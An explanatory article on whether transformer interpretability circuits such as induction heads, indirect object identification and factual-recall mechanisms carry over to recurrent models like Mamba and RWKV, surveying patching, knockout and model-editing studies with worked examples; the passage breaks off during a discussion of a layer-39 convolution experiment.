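# Do transformer circuits carry over to Mamba, RWKV and other recurrent language models?

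## Transformer circuits and how recurrent language models work

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the model computes that prediction. Many of its best-known results are circuits, which are sets of components that together produce one behaviour. Researchers found most of these circuits in transformers, which move information between tokens through attention, an operation that lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still names the transformer as the field's primary subject of study.

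Unlike transformers, Mamba, RWKV and related models are recurrent, meaning that they carry a fixed-size memory from token to token and update it at each step. For some years they were mainly a research alternative, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite 4.0-H and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 are all hybrids, in which most token-mixing layers are recurrent or linear-attention layers and the rest use ordinary attention. If transformer circuits do not carry over to recurrent layers, much of what interpretability research has established applies to only a minority of the token-mixing layers in such models.

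A practical reason to build hybrids is that a few attention layers can improve a recurrent model's predictions. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, compared models of 350 million parameters by perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). A pure Mamba-2 with 48 layers scored 8.60 and a strong transformer scored 8.68. Replacing six of the 48 layers with attention lowered perplexity to 8.26, but using many more attention layers raised it again.

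### Circuits and the tests for them

Each token position in a transformer has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the final vector is a sum of contributions that researchers can trace to particular components. These components are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions through several heads working in parallel.

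A head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then writes the weighted sum of the values into the residual stream. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the graph of all such computations. Its nodes are components (or learned directions in the activations), and its edges are the routes by which information flows between them.

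To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers alter it and measure the effect on the model's output, usually with the logit difference. In its last step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities is the exponential of this difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right answer about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

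Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as if it were a constant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found zero ablation noisy and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts.

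Activation patching, also known as interchange intervention or resample ablation, replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on another prompt. Suppose one prompt should end in "Mary" and a second, identical apart from the names, should end in "Anna". If copying a single head's activation from the second run into the first lowers the score of "Mary", the head was carrying information about which name to output. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, a finer version that applies the replacement only along chosen routes, separating a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

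### Two transformer circuits

The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern. In an example from Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023), a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once and has now reached "Harry" again, and the model should predict "Potter". The circuit uses two attention heads. At the first "Potter", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into the residual stream at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head attends to the position whose preceding token matches the current one, which is "Potter", and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token. The induction head must be in a later layer because it reads what the previous-token head wrote.

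Wang and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens to test for induction heads, whose discovery they credit to Elhage and colleagues (2021). An induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the logit of that following token. Because the tokens are random, the model can't simply be completing a familiar phrase.

They studied a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main path has three stages.

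At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated and where it appeared earlier. A pair of induction heads produces the same signal less directly, using the output of previous-token heads. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and use this signal to change the queries of the name-mover heads, which attend to names and copy them. This steers the name-mover heads' attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

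The evidence for the circuit's main path is good. Name-mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, the heads' output ranked that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

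But the account is incomplete. Ablating all the name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that had been doing other things took over the copying. A search for the worst cases also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs largely unexamined. The induction heads also unexpectedly passed on a position instead of predicting the next token, so even in a transformer, a head's name is not enough to tell what it does in a given circuit.

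Both circuits are old by the standards of a field that now studies models thousands of times larger, but researchers still use them as reference points. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to IOI in GPT-2 small, partly because new findings could be compared with the known circuit.

### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba also has a residual stream, and every block adds its output to it. The difference lies in what happens between reading and writing. Gu and Dao stack a single kind of block from bottom to top, and each block takes five steps:

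1. **Input projection.** Two linear maps turn the residual vector into two vectors, each twice as wide. One enters the main branch, where each of its entries is called a channel. The other becomes the gate.
2. **Short convolution.** In each channel, a small filter replaces the current value with a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. A smooth nonlinear function, the SiLU, follows.
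3. **State-space model (SSM).** Each channel updates its own recurrent state and reads an output from it.
4. **Gate.** The block passes the second vector through a SiLU and multiplies it, channel by channel, with the SSM's output. Nothing moves between positions here.
5. **Output projection.** A last linear map brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

Information can therefore travel between tokens either through the convolution, over a few positions, or through the SSM, over any distance. The convolution alone can mix a token with its predecessor, as the previous-token head does in a transformer's induction circuit.

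The SSM treats each channel separately. Let $x_t$ be the channel's input at token $t$, a single number, and $h_t$ its state, a short list of numbers (16 in the released Mamba models). Then

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t ,$$

and the channel's output at that token is

$$y_t = D x_t + C_t h_t .$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the new input enters it, and $C_t$ how the state feeds the output $y_t$. $D$ is a learned constant that lets the input bypass the state. Earlier state-space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every token. Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a timestep $\Delta_t$ at each token from the current activations, which Gu and Dao call selection. On a task that requires copying marked tokens from among irrelevant ones at irregular spacing, a Mamba block with an older, non-selective SSM reached 56.4% accuracy, and the selective version reached 99.8%.

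The timestep controls both forgetting and writing. Mamba sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is learned and always negative, so every entry of $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and $B_t$ grows with $\Delta_t$. A large timestep wipes the state and stores the current token, while a small one preserves the state and nearly ignores the token. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one number of state, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the update reduces to

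$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

with a gate value $g_t$ between 0 and 1. A timestep of 3 then keeps about 5% of the old state, and a timestep of 0.05 keeps about 95%.

### The implicit attention matrix

Because the update is linear in the state, one can expand it and write each output as a weighted sum of all the inputs so far. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this in order to compare Mamba with attention. Leaving out the $D$ term, the weight that output $i$ places on input $j$ is

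$$\alpha_{i,j} = C_i \, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1} \, B_j .$$

Input $j$ enters the state through $B_j$, shrinks at every later step, and leaves through $C_i$. Together, these steps determine the weight of input $j$ in output $i$, and these weights form the implicit attention matrix.

A case with three tokens and one number of state shows the arithmetic. Take gate values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, so that $B$ is 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and $A$ is 0.2, 0.9, 0.5. Let $C$ be 1, 1, 3, and let the inputs be 5, 2 and 4. Starting from an empty state, the recurrence gives

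- $h_1 = 0.8 \times 5 = 4$
- $h_2 = 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3.8$
- $h_3 = 0.5 \times 3.8 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3.9$

and the third output is $3 \times 3.9 = 11.7$. The implicit attention matrix for the same sequence is

| | weight on token 1 | weight on token 2 | weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| output 2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0 |
| output 3 | 1.08 | 0.15 | 1.50 |

The last row gives $1.08 \times 5 + 0.15 \times 2 + 1.50 \times 4 = 11.7$, as it must. A nonzero $D$ would be added to each diagonal entry.

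Two differences from a transformer's attention are already visible. The last row sums to 2.73, because no softmax forces the weights to sum to one, and with other values of $C$ they could be negative. Also, the weight of token 1 on output 3 contains the factors 0.9 and 0.5, which the tokens in between and at the end contributed. In a transformer, the raw score between two tokens depends on their own query and key, and other tokens matter only through the softmax. In this Mamba channel token 2 barely entered the state, and no later token can single it out and give it more weight relative to token 1. (A channel with 16 numbers of state has more room, since $C$ can favour some of them over others.)

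The matrix is exact for the prompt it comes from, but changing a token also changes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$, so the weights do not predict what the layer would output for a different token. Ali and colleagues' matrix covers only the SSM. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends it to include the convolution and the gate.

The number of matrices is a more practical obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention matrices per prompt. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has about 98,000 implicit matrices, one for each of the 2,048 channels in each of its 48 layers. *LaTIM* (2025), which proposes another way to measure each token's contribution, calls manual inspection unfeasible at that scale.

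### Heads and delta rules in later models

Mamba-2 reduces the number of implicit attention matrices by grouping channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. In the first Mamba, every channel has its own decay. In Mamba-2, according to *Transformers are SSMs*, all the channels of a head share a single decay factor $a_t$, a number between 0 and 1, and therefore one implicit attention matrix. Its entries are $(C_i \cdot B_j)\, a_i \cdots a_{j+1}$, where $C$ is the query and $B$ the key. As in a transformer, the query is multiplied by the key, but there is no softmax, and an extra factor accounts for the decay between the two tokens. With $x$ as the value, the layer amounts to linear attention with decay. With heads of 64 channels, the 2,048 channels of the example above would make 32 heads per layer, few enough for a researcher to examine one at a time. The simplification also speeds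 up training and permits states eight or more times larger.

The state of such a head is a matrix $S$ that works as a lookup table. Writing adds the product of a value $v_t$ and a key $k_t$, and reading multiplies the matrix by a query, which returns mostly the values whose keys resemble it. Mamba-2's update, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ (with the decay now written as $\alpha_t$), has an obvious weakness: to fade one entry it must fade all of them equally. Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, adds a delta rule, which corrects the entry stored under the current key and leaves unrelated keys alone:

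$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

The term with the minus sign removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the table holds under $k_t$, and the last term writes the same fraction of the new value. Suppose the table holds 10 under a key of length one and the new value for that key is 4. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ and no decay, the entry becomes 7, halfway between old and new. Mamba-2's update without decay would make it 14. The gate $\alpha_t$ can still clear the whole table at once, for instance when the text changes subject.

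RWKV-7, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, loosens the same rule. In the notation used above, its update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t (a_t \odot \hat\kappa_t)^\top\right) + v_t \tilde k_t^\top ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The decay $w_t$ and the removal rate $a_t$ are now vectors, so different columns of the state can fade and change at different speeds. The key for removal, $\hat\kappa_t$, is separate from the key for writing, $\tilde k_t$, and the model can erase under one key while storing under another. Each head's state is a 64-by-64 matrix. In place of a short convolution RWKV-7 has a token shift, which blends each token's vector with the previous token's in learned proportions. Both delta-rule models still allow an implicit attention matrix, with one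 weight per head for each pair of tokens, but a whole product of matrices now stands where Mamba-2 has a product of single numbers.

### Parts without a counterpart

Anyone who wants to carry a transformer circuit across must first decide which parts correspond, and for some parts there is no good answer.

| Model | Smallest unit with its own token-to-token weights | What the layer keeps of earlier text | Separate MLP |
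|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | attention head | keys and values of every token | yes |
| Mamba | channel | 16 numbers per channel, plus the last few inputs to the convolution | no |
| Mamba-2 | head of 64 or 128 channels | one matrix per head, plus the last few inputs to the convolution | no, in the basic design |
| Gated DeltaNet | head | one matrix per head, plus the last few inputs to the convolution | yes |
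| RWKV-7 | head | one 64-by-64 matrix per head, plus the previous token's vector | yes |

The first Mamba has no attention heads. *Transformers are SSMs* describes its channels as heads of size one, which is mathematically correct but gives thousands of heads per layer, compared with twelve in GPT-2 small. All channels in a layer also share the same keys and queries ($B$ and $C$) and differ only in their values, decay and timestep. A claim such as "this head moves the name" therefore has no obvious equivalent in this model.

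Mamba also lacks a separate MLP. Its projections, nonlinearity and gate fill that role, in the same block as the SSM that mixes tokens. Much work on transformers assumes that attention moves information and MLPs transform it or retrieve facts. Researchers can ablate all of a transformer's MLPs and leave attention intact, but they can't run that experiment directly on Mamba and have to choose which parts of the block to ablate instead.

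Gu and Dao point out that attention does not compress its context, but stores keys and values for every token it has read. A recurrent layer has to keep what it will need later in a fixed-size state, which limits how much it can copy back exactly. Researchers can intervene on this state in a new way, because patching it at one position replaces nearly everything the layer has retained of the text so far. The nearest equivalent in a transformer would be to patch a layer's stored keys and values at every earlier position together.

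## Factual recall in Mamba

To complete "Michael Jordan professionally played", a language model has to recall a fact that the prompt does not contain. Before Mamba appeared, researchers had a fairly detailed account of how GPT-style transformers do this, and it became one of the first transformer findings they tested on a recurrent language model.

### The account from transformers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced recall in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens to obscure the subject. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back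 8.7 of those points, nearly half the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described how a fact gets from the subject to the last token of the prompt. In their account, early MLPs first add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, a step they call enrichment. When they read GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" as a ranking over the vocabulary, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation (for example, "professionally played") reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers move the matching attribute from the subject to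 that token.

Mamba has neither attention heads nor separate MLPs, so if it recalls facts in the same steps, other components must carry them out.

### Patching inside a Mamba block

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested this on Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers and was the largest model in its family, and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Their activation patching takes three runs:

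1. **Clean run.** The model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts "basketball". The researchers store its internal vectors.
2. **Corrupted run.** They replace the subject with "Pelé", and the model predicts "soccer".
3. **Patched run.** They repeat the Pelé prompt but overwrite one vector with its counterpart from the Jordan run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

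If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the indirect effect of the overwritten vector is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4, so this one vector recovers 40% of the probability lost by changing the subject. Swapping the subject has an advantage over adding noise because every activation comes from an ordinary sentence, so the model never processes vectors unlike those it normally produces.

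The researchers patched four kinds of vector: the residual stream, the output $s$ of the convolution and SSM, the gate $g$, and the block's output $o = W_o(s \odot g)$. They averaged the results across 400 facts from six relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. For $s$, $g$ and $o$, they patched about ten neighbouring layers together.

In the residual stream, the effects appeared in the same two places as in GPT-2 XL, at the subject's last token in the middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the late layers. The late effect is expected, because overwriting the final token's vector near the top of the network replaces most of the finished computation. The effect at the subject's last token is more informative, because the model has not yet processed the relation at that point.

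At the subject's last token, the residual stream has a strong effect up to layer 46 and almost none afterwards. At the prompt's last token, the effect jumps to 1.0 after layer 46. Sharma and colleagues found that this division between the two tokens is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

The components inside the Mamba block match a transformer's less closely. The SSM output has a large effect in the late layers at the prompt's last token, much as attention does in a transformer. But no component of Mamba behaves like Pythia's MLPs, which have strong effects at the early site and not at the late one. The gate comes closest because it has more effect early than late, but its effects are very weak. The block's output has strong effects at both sites.

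To find out which components matter at the early site, Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream from the clean run while holding either the SSM, the gate or the block's output at its corrupted values. At the subject's last token, in layers before about 27, freezing any of the three greatly reduced the effect of restoring the stream. Freezing the block's output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the SSM. They conclude that the output projection $W_o$ has the largest role.

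That conclusion is shakier than the rest. Freezing the output also freezes whatever the gate and the SSM contribute, so one would expect it to do the most damage. To isolate $W_o$, they subtracted the separate effects of patching $s$ and $g$ from the effect of patching $o$, and some effect remained at the early site. But the block multiplies $s$ by $g$. If both change, by $\Delta s$ and $\Delta g$, their product changes by

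$$\Delta s \odot g + s \odot \Delta g + \Delta s \odot \Delta g ,$$

and patching them one at a time misses the last term. What remains could therefore come from the SSM and the gate changing together, and need not reveal anything special about the matrix.

So Mamba and Pythia share the token position where recall happens, but not a component that specialises in it. This difference matters less if transformers also differ from one another. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 transformers in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Llama models followed the GPT pattern, but in Qwen models the early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because holding those attention layers at corrupted values barely reduced the effect, and the attention result held up only when they zeroed the outputs of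 five consecutive layers. Still, the component responsible seems to vary among transformers too.

Sharma and colleagues speculate that the position might be shared because next-token prediction itself leads any architecture to recall facts at the subject's last token. A model that reads from left to right can't fully recognise a subject before that token, and the recognition is useful from then on. Their own comparison covers one model of each kind.

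### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues also had a way to change a fact directly in the weights, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a matrix $W$ as a memory that maps input vectors (keys) to output vectors (values). These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. In a transformer, the matrix is the down-projection, the second of the MLP's two linear maps. Suppose the model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "France", and the editor wants "England". ROME then takes three steps:

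1. **Find the key.** The editor records the input to $W$ at the subject's last token and averages it over several texts that end in "Emmanuel Macron". The average is the key $k_*$.
2. **Find the value.** Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "England". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Emmanuel Macron is a", so that the rest of its information about him stays intact.
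3. **Insert the pair.** The editor replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*} ,$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text (Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia).

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which the method keeps small for the keys of typical text. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is the product of a column vector and a row vector.

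A Mamba block has no MLP down-projection, but it has three large matrices that could take its place. $W_a$ feeds the convolution and SSM, $W_g$ produces the gate, and $W_o$ produces the block's output. On architectural grounds $W_g$ looks like the best counterpart, because its output never passes through the block's token mixing. Sharma and colleagues tried all three at each layer, on 2,000 edits, and scored them in three ways:

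- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives "England" a higher probability than "France" on the original prompt.
- **Generalization** applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Specificity** checks related subjects. After the edit, "Joe Biden" should still lead to "the United States" and not to "England".

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. A method with perfect efficacy and generalization but a specificity of 0.1 would score only 0.25. None of the scores requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, only that it rank above the old one.

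ROME scored well in a range of early and middle layers with any of the three matrices. Editing $W_o$ worked best overall, with better generalization and competitive specificity. Edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly in early layers. Scores for $W_g$, the natural candidate, dropped suddenly in the middle layers, and on their project page Sharma and colleagues call it unpredictable after layer 30. Scores for $W_g$ and $W_o$ fell after layer 43, close to where patching at the subject's last token stops having an effect.

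The results show clearly that the editing method works on Mamba with little change, but they are much weaker evidence about where Mamba stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing effects in transformers predicted edit success only very weakly. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact at a layer that did not originally supply it. The Mamba results give a further reason for caution, since the edit works on three different matrices and the choice of matrix makes little difference at most layers.

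$W_o$ is also an imperfect stand-in for the down-projection. A transformer's MLP and attention layer each have their own output matrix, but in Mamba everything the block computes goes through $W_o$, including information the SSM has carried over from earlier tokens.

### Relations as linear maps

Patching shows where a fact passes through the model but not how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested one simple possibility, using a method from Hernandez and colleagues (2023). For a relation such as "capital city of", a single linear map might turn the enriched vector for any country into the vector that predicts its capital:

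$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J \mathbf{s} + b .$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer and $F$ is the rest of the model's computation for relation $r$. The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of $F$ with respect to $\mathbf{s}$, averaged over five examples, and $b$ is the corresponding average offset. The researchers tuned the scale $\beta$, the rank of $J$ and the layer by search. They replaced the model's computation with this map and counted how often it still gave the right answer.

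The linear map was right for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, it did badly on relations with many possible answers. One linear map therefore does not describe most factual relations well in either architecture, and it falls short to about the same extent in both.

### Isolating one token's contribution

The remaining part of the transformer account is when information about the subject reaches the last token. To find out, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, setting the attention score between the last token and each subject token to minus infinity so that its weight is zero after the softmax. Doing this over several neighbouring middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers.

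Unlike a transformer's stored keys and values, a recurrent state has no separate entry for each token. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) swapped this state in two hybrid models, which replaced its information about the whole prefix.

With the implicit attention matrix, one can subtract exactly what a token's SSM input adds to a later output. But the convolution has already mixed earlier tokens into each SSM input. It covers four positions, so if each word in "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the inputs at "is" and "owned" contain traces of both "Beats" and "Music", and the input at "by" contains a trace of "Music". Subtracting the SSM inputs at the two subject tokens leaves these traces in place. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted a single token's term, Mamba could often still use that token in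 copying and recall tasks.

One can't simply subtract the traces as well, because the convolution's output passes through a SiLU, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution, the result is SiLU(2) = 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Nothing in the model assigns the 0.30 difference to one token or the other.

Sharma and colleagues therefore intervened earlier and more crudely, replacing a token's vector just before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in windows of ten layers. This removes the token's own vector from both the convolution and the SSM in those layers. It also removes the token's influence on every later position, not only the last one, and changes the SSM's output at the token itself. The method thus assumes that the average vector is harmless and that damage to the positions in between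 does not cause the result, so they make no strong claims about the last token's own role.

With that caveat, the results on 700 facts look similar to those for transformers. Blocking the subject hurt recall in the very first layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where information about the subject seems to move to later tokens. Blocking only the subject's last token hurt most around layers 20 and 21, which fits the idea that enrichment happens there. Blocking non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%.

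Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, took the opposite approach and cut single connections despite the leak. They zeroed the entry of the implicit attention matrix that links an earlier token to the last token, for every channel or head in nine consecutive layers. Unlike attention knockout, this does not rescale the remaining weights, because no softmax follows. They used 672 facts that all the main models predicted correctly. They tested several sizes of Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, and also Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model built on the first Mamba design. They later added Llama 3 and Mistral.

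| Connection to the last token | Transformers | Mamba and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | large drop when cut in late-middle layers | same | same |
| From the relation | matters most in the earliest layers (GPT-2) | matters in later layers | matters in later layers |
| From the first token | matters in nearly all models | matters little | matters little |
| From the last token itself | matters little | drop, then a sharp rise in the final layers | matters little |

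The first row is the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism because two interventions with different weaknesses agree on the depth. Endy and colleagues place the critical stretch at roughly 70% of the network's depth, and layers 43 to 48 of 64 in the averaging experiment fall at about the same point. The leak is also a smaller worry here, because traces that survive the cut would normally make the cut's effect look smaller than it is.

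For the relation tokens, however, the two studies' results seem to conflict. In the averaging experiment, these tokens have their influence in the early-middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found it in late layers. Both results could be right, because averaging blocks some routes that cutting entries in the SSM's matrix leaves open. The relation is usually next to the end of the prompt, so in early layers the convolution can carry it to the last token without using the SSM. Information can also move between the relation's own tokens. Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the operations that their method can't explain.

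Cutting the last token's connection to itself in Mamba's final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The researchers traced the increase to the last layer but did not explain it. The test contained only facts that the model already got right, so a cut that made the model more confident in its top prediction would also raise this probability. A change in probability after a knockout therefore does not always mean that the cut connection carried information about the fact.

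Endy and colleagues also used Mamba's learned decay rates, which attention lacks. They sorted channels by how slowly their states decay and repeated the subject cut on only a third of them at a time. Cutting the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting every channel, while cutting the fastest third had almost none. This follows partly from the arithmetic, because a channel whose state decays quickly retains little of the subject by the end of the prompt, but it does narrow the search for the channels that carry a fact.

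A third way to handle the convolution is to approximate the SiLU or remove it. To measure contributions, *LaTIM* applies the SiLU separately to each token's share of the convolution, as if the function were additive. This had a lower error than the Taylor approximations tested with it, but in the example above it would still lose the 0.30 that belongs to neither token. Retraining Mamba without that SiLU brings the error to zero at similar task performance, but the retrained model may not recall facts in the same way as the original.

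## Indirect object identification in a 370-million-parameter Mamba

Mamba's convolution is part of the mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI), whereas in studies of factual recall it mostly gets in the way, because it leaks information past the cuts that researchers make. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was the first attempt to find a circuit in a Mamba model, and its results can be compared directly with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

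The answer to an IOI prompt is already in the text, unlike a recalled fact. Mamba has to carry that answer to the last token, mostly in its recurrent state.

### Prompts and scoring

The model, mamba-370m, has 48 layers and is the smallest Mamba that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy. The experiments used Phylliida's *Mamba Lens*, a library that numbers layers from zero, so layer 39 is the fortieth.

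Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used prompts with three names because they found that two-name prompts, like those Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small, made the task too simple and gave misleading results. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and continues "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. Four templates share this structure.

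For activation patching, each prompt needs a corrupted partner with a different answer. The researchers used five corruptions. Three replace the answer's name with a new one, in first, second or third place. If "Lucas" becomes "Emma", for example, the answer becomes "Emma" too. The other two change only a name in the second sentence. Changing "Lauren and Isaac" to "Lauren and Lucas", for example, changes the answer from "Lucas" to "Isaac".

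Let $d$ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The normalized logit difference is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{\left|d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}\right|} .$$

A score of 1 means the patched model behaves as it does on the original prompt, and 0 means it behaves as it does on the corrupted one. If $d$ is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching, the score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso added the absolute value themselves. Without it, a search for the highest score would make the model more wrong on the prompts it already gets wrong.

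### The bottleneck at layer 39

Three experiments single out layer 39. In the first, the researchers patched the input to one layer at one token position, leaving the residual stream itself unchanged. They repeated this for every layer and position, averaging over 80 prompts for each corruption. Patching layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

They then zero-ablated each layer's output in turn and measured the right answer's share of the probability among four candidate names, which is 83% in the intact model. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential. Ablating other layers did little harm, and by repeatedly removing the least useful layer, they
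took out about half of the network with little effect on accuracy. GPT-2 small was about as robust, so this robustness is not specific to Mamba.

The last experiment was a search for the few layers that need to move information between tokens. Because the SSM's input always comes from the convolution, feeding the convolution with activations from the corrupted prompt at every position blocks both of a layer's routes between tokens. The search went as follows:

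1. Corrupt the convolution's input in all 48 layers.
2. Try restoring each layer, and keep the one that improves accuracy most.
3. Repeat step 2 until accuracy reaches about 90%.

The researchers ran this search separately for each combination of template and corruption. Layer 39 was always the first layer restored, and layers 39 and 15 appeared in every final set. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets. (A greedy search like this one finds a small set, though not necessarily the smallest.)

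So the model needs layer 0, but usually not to move names between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that for most of these prompts, layer 0 processes each token in place. Many researchers suspect that a transformer's first layer joins the pieces of multi-token words. These prompts can't show whether Mamba's first layer does the same, because every name is a single token.

A layer's presence in a minimal set is harder to interpret than its absence. The corruption also changes the convolution's input from the current token, leaving only the gate with clean input. A restored layer might therefore be in the set because it processes a name in place. Further experiments show that this does not fully explain layer 39's presence, but nobody has run comparable experiments on layer 15.

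### Moving each name one position forward

The first evidence of what layer 39 does was correlational. The researchers compared what each token adds to the layer's recurrent state with the state at later tokens, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A contribution that the state retains should stay similar to later states. The contributions from the token just after each name stood out. In the example prompt, this would be the comma after "Isaac" rather than "Isaac" itself.

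There were two possible explanations. An earlier layer could have copied each name to the next position in the residual stream, or layer 39's own convolution could be moving it. To separate them, the researchers split the convolution into its terms. In each channel, leaving out a constant, it computes

$$u_t = w_0 x_t + w_{-1} x_{t-1} + w_{-2} x_{t-2} + w_{-3} x_{t-3} ,$$

and they call each term a slice. At the comma after "Isaac", $x_t$ comes from the comma's position and $x_{t-1}$ from the position of "Isaac". If an earlier layer had already moved the name, patching the $w_0$ slice at the comma should change the answer. If layer 39 moves it, patching the $w_{-1}$ slice should.

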